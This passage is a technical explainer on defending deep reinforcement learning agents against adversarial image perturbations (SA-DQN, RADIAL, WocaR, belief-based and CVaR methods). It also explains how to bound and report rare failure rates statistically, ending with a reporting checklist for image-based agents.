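SA-DQN, the agent that Zhang, Chen and colleagues built on this idea, adds a penalty to the usual training loss. If a* is the action the network prefers on the true image s, the penalty is:

max( max over ŝ and a of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c )

The inner maximum runs over all permitted images ŝ and all actions a other than a*, and c is a small positive number. At the roadside, "go" leads "wait" by 0.5 on the worst permitted image, so the penalty is 0.5. Training lowers the penalty until "wait" leads by at least c on every permitted image.

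Checking every possible altered image is impossible, so one version of SA-DQN runs an attack and uses the worst image it finds, which may not be the worst there is. The other version calculates an upper limit on the penalty for any such image, which also makes guarantees possible.

*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning through Adversarial Loss* (Oikarinen, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) introduced RADIAL, which relies entirely on bounds on the network's outputs. It passes a range of values for each pixel x, from x − ε to x + ε, through the network. Each layer computes the lowest and highest outputs that these ranges allow, and the last layer gives a lower and an upper bound for each Q-value. If the lower bound of the chosen action is above the upper bounds of all the others, no image within the pixel ranges can change the decision.

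The training loss penalises overlap between these ranges. For each alternative action it adds:

D · max(0, upper bound of the alternative − lower bound of the chosen action + D/2)

D is the gap between the two actions' values on the true image. In the roadside example, "wait" ranges from 4.45 to 5.55 and "go" from 3.85 to 4.95. With D = 0.6, the loss is 0.6 × (0.5 + 0.3) = 0.48. A third action worth 1.0 with an upper bound of 4.6 would overlap with "wait" by only 0.15, but D would be 4, so its loss would be 4 × (0.15 + 2) = 8.6. Training therefore concentrates on mistakes that lose a lot of value and puts less weight on confusion between actions that are about equally good.

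WocaR, from *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking* (2022), also estimates what a mistake would lead to. It learns a second, worst-case value W alongside the ordinary one:

W(s, a) = average of ( r + γ · min W(s′, a′) )

The minimum is taken over the actions a′ that an attacker could make the agent take in s′. At the roadside, the attacker can cause either action, so W uses the worse one. Training then favours policies with good worst-case and ordinary values. SA-DQN and RADIAL are meant to keep the agent's decision at the roadside stable, while WocaR can also train it to avoid places where a single wrong decision would be fatal.

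### Scores with and without an attacker

Oikarinen and colleagues compared an ordinary DQN with two defended agents, SA-DQN and RADIAL, on four Atari games, averaging each result over 20 runs. The attack adjusts the image in ten steps to change the agent's action. Both defended agents had trained for image changes of up to 1/255.

| Game | Agent | No attack | 1/255 | 3/255 | 5/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
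| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −21 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −20 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 |
| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 |
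| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 |

Altering pixels by one brightness level can drop the ordinary DQN from a perfect score at Pong to the worst possible one. Both defences, SA-DQN and RADIAL, withstand alterations at the limit they trained for and lose little in ordinary play. SA-DQN scores about 12% lower at Freeway and 7% lower at Bank Heist, while RADIAL loses almost nothing. Against larger alterations, protection varies from game to game.

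RADIAL reduced reward more when Oikarinen and colleagues applied it to PPO agents in CoinRun, the platform game with lava. On training levels, the average reward fell from 8.3 to 7.1. On new levels, both agents got about 6.7 without an attacker. Under attack at 5/255, the ordinary agent dropped to 3.4 while the RADIAL agent stayed at 6.7.

### What a certificate guarantees

Because the bounds cover every permitted image, researchers can count the decisions that no attacker could have changed. With pixel changes limited to 1/255, these made up 100% of SA-DQN's decisions in Pong and Freeway. In Road Runner, Oikarinen and colleagues certified 60% of SA-DQN's decisions and 99.4% of RADIAL's.

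Certifying 99.4% of decisions may not be enough for an agent meant to avoid catastrophes, because about six in every 1,000 would have no guarantee and a single step can end in lava. The certificate also guarantees only that the agent will choose the same action as it would on the unaltered image, even if that action leads into lava.

The attack in the table is designed to change the agent's action, whether or not the new action is worse, which may be why RADIAL's Freeway score rises slightly under attack. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore added a harsher test in which the agent always takes the action with the lowest estimated value among those the bounds allow. At 1/255 in Road Runner, RADIAL scored 45,770 on this test and SA-DQN scored 0. The bounds can include actions that no real image would trigger, so the 0 doesn't prove that such an attack exists, but it does mean that SA-DQN's score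 of 44,300 in the table isn't guaranteed under other attacks.

### Defences that looked stronger than they were

Later studies confirmed that a high score under one attack can be misleading. "Smoothed" agents add random noise to the image so that no exact pixel pattern matters much. *Breaking the Barrier* (2024) showed that earlier researchers had tested smoothed DQNs with an attack that did not account for the noise. That attack reduced the reward of the paper's own smoothed agents by 23.6% on average, while one designed for smoothed agents reduced it by 61.8%. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) also argues that earlier robust methods did not withstand stronger attacks.

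More elaborate attacks are not always stronger. In *RoAd-RL* (2026), a benchmark that pairs attacks with defences, a one-step attack harmed a DQN on a lunar-landing task more than a multi-step attack did. On the small map used by Venkatesh and colleagues, a standard ten-step attack barely affected the undefended agent, although the tailored attack had ruined its performance.

Defences can also fail against changes they were not designed for. *Adversarial Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Requires Redefining Robustness* (2023) altered brightness, contrast, rotation and compression artefacts without tailoring the changes to any particular network. Ordinary agents held up better than agents trained with RADIAL or the SA method. These changes are closer to real camera conditions than single-level adjustments are, so a designer who expects bad lighting rather than an attacker could make an agent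 less robust by adding either defence. Oikarinen and colleagues themselves warn that terms like "certified defense" can make non-experts overconfident.

*Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) uses an image generator to change what a game image shows, for example by moving the ball in Pong and nothing else. This bypassed strong defences that use similar generators to clean up images. Each false image took about 0.2 seconds to produce. An Atari agent that acts on every fourth frame chooses an action every 0.07 seconds, so at that speed the attack is too slow for a game played in real time, though not for a simulator that waits for each image.

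### Must robustness cost performance?

*Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024) argues that the best ordinary policy is also the best robust one, provided the permitted alterations almost never change which action is truly best. It attributes the failures to errors in the learned Q-values. A network can have a low average error and still be badly wrong in a few narrow regions, and an attacker will look for those regions. The paper's agent, CAR-DQN, therefore trains to reduce the largest error rather than the average. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) extends the analysis to methods that learn a policy directly.

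The assumption is reasonable when the limit is one brightness level, because a change that small wouldn't affect how anyone plays Pong. It fails when the attacker can move the ball, and in the three-state example. In those cases, the agent has to reason about which state it might really be in. In *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, Sun and Zheng (2024) have the agent keep a set of possible true states that fit everything it has seen and done. The agent scores each action by its lowest Q-value over that set and takes the action with the highest score.

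Venkatesh and colleagues found that most of the protection comes from using this rule when the agent chooses an action, so training alone can't replace it. On their small map, the agent with the rule averaged 3.7 without an attacker and 2.0 with one, compared with 4.1 and −20.8 for the ordinary agent. On a coarser grid of 25 cells, where an attacker could shift the reported position by a whole cell, the rule made the agent so cautious that 70% of episodes without an attacker ran to the 1,000-step limit. Performance without an attack suffered less in Sun and Zheng's Atari tests, where the agent scored 19.9 instead of 21 at Pong and 28.8 instead of 34 at Freeway.

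### Whether CVaR helps

Sun and Zheng's agent prepares for the worst state it might currently be in, whereas a CVaR agent assumes it knows its state and prepares for the worst outcomes that might follow. In Chow and colleagues' result, CVaR's imaginary adversary changes transition probabilities but leaves the observations correct.

A false image can corrupt the tail estimate. In the earlier table of quantiles, crossing the ice had an estimated mean of 6 and a CVaR of −13 at α = 0.2, so the cautious agent went around. Suppose an altered image makes the weak ice look solid, and all ten estimated quantiles for crossing become 14. The CVaR rises by 27 but the mean by only 8, because the tail estimate depended more on seeing the danger. The cautious agent now crosses at every α. An attacker could also stop the robot by making safe ground look dangerous.

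Risk-averse training may still help against altered images, because a false image harms the agent by making it take a wrong action, which from outside can look like a slip. *Towards Safe Reinforcement Learning via Constraining Conditional Value-at-Risk* (2022) connects the two kinds of disturbance theoretically, and its PPO agents with a CVaR constraint were more robust than competing methods on simulated robots. Suppose a robot's moves go wrong 5% of the time in training. An attacker who forces one such error in an episode makes it 20 times as likely, which is within the CVaR adversary's budget at α = 0.05. Forcing two errors requires a factor of 400, which corresponds to α = 0.0025. An attacker who can alter every frame soon exceeds any practical budget.

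Caution can also help by leaving a margin for error. Li, Panda and Xiang (2026), in *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations*, trained Q-networks to maximise exponential utility, a risk measure roughly equal to the mean return minus a multiple of its variance. They then calculated a return that the policy should exceed on average under any permitted alteration. Risk-averse training generally raised this guaranteed return, especially when the attacker had more freedom, but too much caution lowered it again.

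One task in the study shows how risk aversion can help against altered observations. A machine wears out through ten levels, and the agent loses 2 points if it repairs the machine early or 5 if it waits until the machine fails. A risk-averse agent repairs sooner. If it normally does so at level 5 and a neutral agent at level 7, an attacker who makes the wear look two levels lower delays each repair by two levels. The risk-averse agent still repairs in time, at level 7, but the neutral agent waits until the machine has failed at level 9. The agents in this study read a few numbers instead of images, and the calculation assumes that the attacker alters only the first observation.

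Learning a return distribution may help on its own. In *Exploring the Training Robustness of Distributional Reinforcement Learning against Noisy State Observations*, Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2021) attacked DQN, C51 and QR-DQN throughout training and compared each agent's final score with its score after clean training. In Breakout, with perturbations limited to 0.0005, DQN kept 30% of its score, C51 61% and QR-DQN 107%. On a pole-balancing task with a limit of 0.05, the figures were 35%, 76% and 26%, so QR-DQN went from best to worst. Sun and colleagues attribute C51's advantage to its training loss, which limits how strongly a false observation can disturb learning. Because the attacks took place during training, the results don't show that a finished agent would withstand one. All three agents also chose actions by their mean return.

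No published study appears to have attacked a trained CVaR Q-network that acts from images. Such a test would have to target the low quantiles of the predicted return, because an attack on the mean might barely change them and make it seem that the agent's caution protects it.

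## Measuring how often rare failures occur

A few dozen test episodes without a failure are weak evidence that failures are rare, even when nobody is attacking the agent. A reliability claim needs to state an upper limit on the failure rate, what counts as a failure, which trained network the tester ran and which environments the episodes came from.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose an agent fails in each episode with probability p, independently of the other episodes. The chance of n clean episodes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

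(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. An agent with a failure rate above the limit would produce such a failure-free record less than 5% of the time. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues recommended the rule to surgeons who had seen no complications in a series of operations (*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, 1995).

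| Clean episodes | 95% upper limit on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

Delfosse and Blüml ran 30 episodes of each game version, so an agent that never failed in those episodes could still have a failure rate of 9%.

Each failure during testing raises the number of episodes needed to show that the failure rate is below a given limit. In *CORE-RL*, GS, Ravi and colleagues (2026) calculated that showing a rate below 5% with 90% confidence takes 45 episodes with no failures, 77 with one, 184 with five and 306 with ten. A tester who checks several conditions also needs a higher confidence level for each, because one of them may look safe by luck. For ten conditions at 95% overall confidence, the upper limit on each failure rate after n episodes without a failure rises from about 3/n to about 5.3/n.

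The formula requires independent episodes, so GS and colleagues reset the simulator for each episode and draw a new starting state and new noise. If a tester instead plays 200 episodes on 20 layouts, ten on each, and the agent either always or never fails on a given layout, the tester has only 20 independent results. Even if the tester sees no failures, the agent could still fail on up to 14% of layouts.

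The limit also applies only to the environments that the tester sampled. One agent in *CORE-RL*, trained with a cost multiplier, had to steer a simulated robot to a goal. It failed in 2.9% of 10,000 episodes, and the upper limit on its failure rate was 3.3%. That limit was correct for the conditions tested, but when the researchers added noise scaled to a tenth of each sensor's range, the agent failed in 67% of episodes.

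The definition of failure mattered almost as much. An episode counted as a failure if the robot missed the goal or its total safety cost exceeded 100. With small disturbances, the average upper limit on this agent's failure rate was 3.3%. Lowering the allowed cost to 25, the value used in its training, raised that limit to 47.5%. The agents in this study learned with PPO and TRPO, one training run each, and none was an image-based Q-learner.

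### Two bad episodes out of 200

Estimating CVaR takes more episodes than estimating a mean because CVaR uses only the worst fraction α of them. At α = 0.01, only two of 200 episodes contribute to the estimate.

A shortcut that returns −100 in 1% of episodes and 10 otherwise has a true CVaR of −100 at α = 0.01. With 200 episodes, the estimate is the average of the two worst returns. There is a 13% chance that no disaster occurs, which gives an estimate of 10, and a 27% chance that exactly one occurs, which gives −45. Both errors make the agent look safer than it is. The estimate is correct in the remaining 60% of cases.

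The bootstrap is a common way to put an interval around such an estimate. It resamples the recorded results many times and recalculates the figure each time, so it can't account for a failure that isn't in those results. After 200 episodes without a failure, its interval for the CVaR would run from 10 to 10. Under the 3/n rule, however, the failure rate could be as high as 1.5%, and at that rate the CVaR is −100.

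Estimating a rare failure rate takes even more episodes than showing that it is low. *Safe Start* (2026) gives a formula for the number of episodes that guarantees a chosen relative accuracy. To estimate a rate of one in 1,000 to within half its value with 95% confidence, the formula gives about 80,000 episodes, though fewer may be enough in practice because it relies on few assumptions. By comparison, 3,000 episodes without a failure would be enough to show that a rate is below one in 1,000.

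### Looking for failures on purpose

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018), in *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, trained a simulated humanoid to stay standing. The typical agent fell about once in 110,000 episodes, so a tester would need more than 300,000 random episodes, more than training had taken, for a 95% chance of seeing at least one fall. When they tested 50 versions of the agent saved during training, 36 never fell, so random testing could not show which of the 36 was safest.

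To find failures faster, they trained a second network to predict failure from the starting conditions. It learned from earlier, weaker versions of the agent, which fell more often. They then started test episodes from the conditions with the highest predicted risk. This method found a fall in a median of 33 episodes instead of 110,000, and a crash in a driving simulator in 5 instead of 1,000.

Choosing hard cases exaggerates the failure rate unless the tester corrects for it. Suppose 1% of starting positions are hard, and the agent fails in a tenth of those and never fails elsewhere. Its true failure rate is one in 1,000. A tester who draws hard positions half the time sees about 50 failures in 1,000 episodes. Hard positions are 50 times too common in this test, so the tester counts each failure as 1/50. The corrected rate is again one in 1,000, but it is based on about 50 observed failures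 instead of the one expected from ordinary sampling.

With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three, while random testing needed 510,000. The method assumes that the final agent fails in ways related to how its predecessors failed. If the agent fails in a new way, the predictor may direct tests away from the conditions that cause the failure.

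### Episodes, training runs and training time

Repeating a training run with a different seed, the number that starts the random-number generator, can produce a very different agent. Suppose nine of ten runs produce agents that never fall through the ice, and the tenth produces one that falls through in 20% of its episodes. The average failure rate is 2%, but none of the ten agents has that rate. A tester who plays 10,000 clean episodes with one of the good agents can put an upper limit of 0.03% on that network's failure rate, which is enough if the same network goes into use but not for a claim about the algorithm. Even if all ten runs had produced safe agents, the exact formula would give an upper limit of 26% on the share of future runs that produce unsafe ones.

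*Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, puts it bluntly: "Reporting one seed is not evaluation. It is an anecdote."

Performance also changes during training. Lipton and colleagues' DQN kept switching between a good policy and one that walked off the edge, so its safety depended on when training stopped.

*Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) proposed seven measures that separate these sources of variation. It measures spread with the interquartile range, the distance between the 25th and 75th percentiles, and the lower tail with CVaR.

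| Variation | Spread | Lower tail |
|---|---|---|
| Over training time | Interquartile range of the changes in score | CVaR of the changes between successive tests; CVaR of the drawdown |
| Between training runs | Interquartile range across runs | CVaR of the final scores |
| Between episodes of one trained agent | Interquartile range across episodes | CVaR across episodes |

The drawdown is the fall from the best score so far. If successive tests give 10, 50, 45, 20 and 60, the largest single drop is 25, from 45 to 20, but the largest drawdown is 30, from 50 to 20. The drawdown can therefore show a gradual loss of skill that no single drop would show.

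Chan and colleagues compared DQN, C51, IQN and a version of Rainbow on 60 Atari games, with five training runs per game. Rainbow had a significantly better median score than IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The comparison did not vary α, so it doesn't show whether caution makes training more reliable. Five runs are also very few for a tail measure, since at any α up to 0.2 the CVaR across runs is the score of the worst run. The researchers ranked the algorithms within each game, so the results show which was more reliable but not by how much. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) still builds on these reliability measures and reports CVaR across episodes of each trained agent.

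### An average that leaves out the worst runs

The most influential advice on comparing deep reinforcement learning algorithms is meant to stop researchers from mistaking lucky runs for progress, not to measure rare failures. For *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021), Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on 26 Atari games. They found that the usual summary, the median score across games, could need 50 to 100 runs to be dependable.

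They recommend the interquartile mean, the trimmed average that Delfosse and Blüml used, but taken over training runs instead of episodes. They show its uncertainty with a bootstrap that resamples the runs separately for each game. In their tests, the intervals were too narrow with three runs but good with ten. On a larger Atari comparison, the intervals for C51 and for a DQN trained with the Adam optimiser overlapped considerably, so C51's apparent advantage over DQN is less secure than single scores suggest.

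Dropping the lowest quarter of runs can hide unsafe agents. Suppose a designer trains 20 agents with each of two methods. All the agents from method A score 80. With method B, 18 agents score 90 and two score −50 because they fall through the ice every time.

| Summary | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|
| Interquartile mean | 80 | 90 |
| Mean | 80 | 76 |
| CVaR across runs at α = 0.1 | 80 | −50 |
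| Average shortfall below 80 | 0 | 13 |

Method B scores best on the interquartile mean, and the 95% bootstrap interval doesn't reflect the bad runs. It runs from 90 to 90 because the mean changes only when a resample contains at least six bad runs, which happens about 1% of the time.

Agarwal and colleagues also recommend two summaries that include the bad runs. A performance profile plots the share of runs that exceed each score. For method B, it would show that a tenth of the runs scored −50 or lower. The optimality gap is the average shortfall below a chosen score, a quantity that also appears in Rockafellar and Uryasev's formula for CVaR.

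### Why cautious training is itself unstable

Risk-averse training often varies more from run to run because the agent learns from so few bad episodes. This is most visible in policy-gradient methods. In the standard version for CVaR, the agent plays a batch of episodes and learns only from the worst fraction α. Luo and Delage (2026), in *Boosting CVaR Policy Optimization with Quantile Gradients*, used batches of 20 episodes, so at α = 0.1 the agent learns from only two of them. If the agent finds a good safe route, that episode has no effect because its return is too high.

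Sometimes the agent learns nothing even from the two worst episodes. Each one affects the update in proportion to how far its return falls below the batch's VaR. In Luo and Delage's maze, an agent that wanders for 100 moves without reaching the goal or the risky cell gets a return of −100. If the worst episodes all end this way, VaR is also −100, so none of them falls below it and the policy doesn't change. The standard method failed to learn a reasonable policy in this maze.

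*Return Capping* (2025) keeps every episode but cuts off returns above a threshold, so the agent gains nothing from exceptional luck. Without discounting, spreading the cap over the individual steps gives the same reward that Muni and colleagues derived from the budget. The threshold should be the best policy's VaR, which a designer usually doesn't know. Luo and Delage instead add a second learning signal based on VaR, which has a valid step-by-step equation and can use all the data. In the maze, with ten seeds per method, their agent quickly settled on the safe route. Return capping also earned high returns, but not every seed ended with the safe route.

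Q-learning keeps good episodes, but accidents are still scarce in its training data. If one episode in 100 ends in an accident and episodes last 200 steps, accidents make up one stored transition in 20,000. With batches of 32 transitions, about one batch in 625 includes an accident. When one does, Deep CVaR Q-learning magnifies the correction by dividing by the risk level, so training alternates between long periods without any evidence about accidents and sudden, large changes.

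Caution makes the shortage worse, because an agent that overestimates a danger stays away and may never find out, while one that underestimates it will eventually run into it and correct the estimate. Suppose a bridge fails once in 100 crossings, but one of those failures comes on the agent's second attempt. The agent has then recorded a failure rate of 50%, and if it avoids the bridge from then on, it will never correct that figure. Wu and colleagues' rule of trying neglected actions first reduces this problem in a simulated market but could be dangerous for a real robot.

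*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Iterated CVaR Reinforcement Learning with a Generative Model* (2025) analyses nested CVaR when α is below the probability of every possible transition. The agent then has to find the worst possible path, and the number of samples it needs depends on how often the worst next state appears. By the 3/n rule, it takes about 3,000 tries to have a 95% chance of seeing a transition with probability one in 1,000 at least once. The agent needs that many tries for each action in each state, even if it can restart the simulator in any state.

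### A minimum report for an agent that sees only images

Stanko and Macek gave no failure rate for Ice Lake. Someone who repeated the experiment could support a claim of risk avoidance with the following:

1. **A definition of failure, fixed before testing.** The report should count falls through the ice and crossings that run out of time separately, so that an agent can't look safe by standing still.
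2. **At least ten training runs.** The same number of plain DQN agents should train on the same lake for comparison.
3. **10,000 new episodes per network at each α.** The tester first chooses which saved copy to use and switches off learning. The choice needs its own episodes, because a copy picked for its high score was probably lucky as well as good. An Ice Lake episode lasts at most 500 game updates, so the test takes at most half as much play as training did.
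4. **Results for every network, including the worst.** These are the number of failures, the 95% upper limit, the mean return and the CVaR, with the number of episodes behind it. At α = 0.01, that number is 100.
5. **The network's own CVaR estimate beside the measured one**, both with discounting. Hau and colleagues' refutation means that the estimate may be too high even after perfect training.
6. **Separate failure counts for rearranged lakes, altered images and changed ice.** For the rearranged lakes, the number of different layouts matters more than the number of episodes. One clean crossing on each of 1,000 random lakes would limit the failure rate on new lakes of that kind to 0.3%, while 1,000 crossings of the original lake would provide no limit for new ones.
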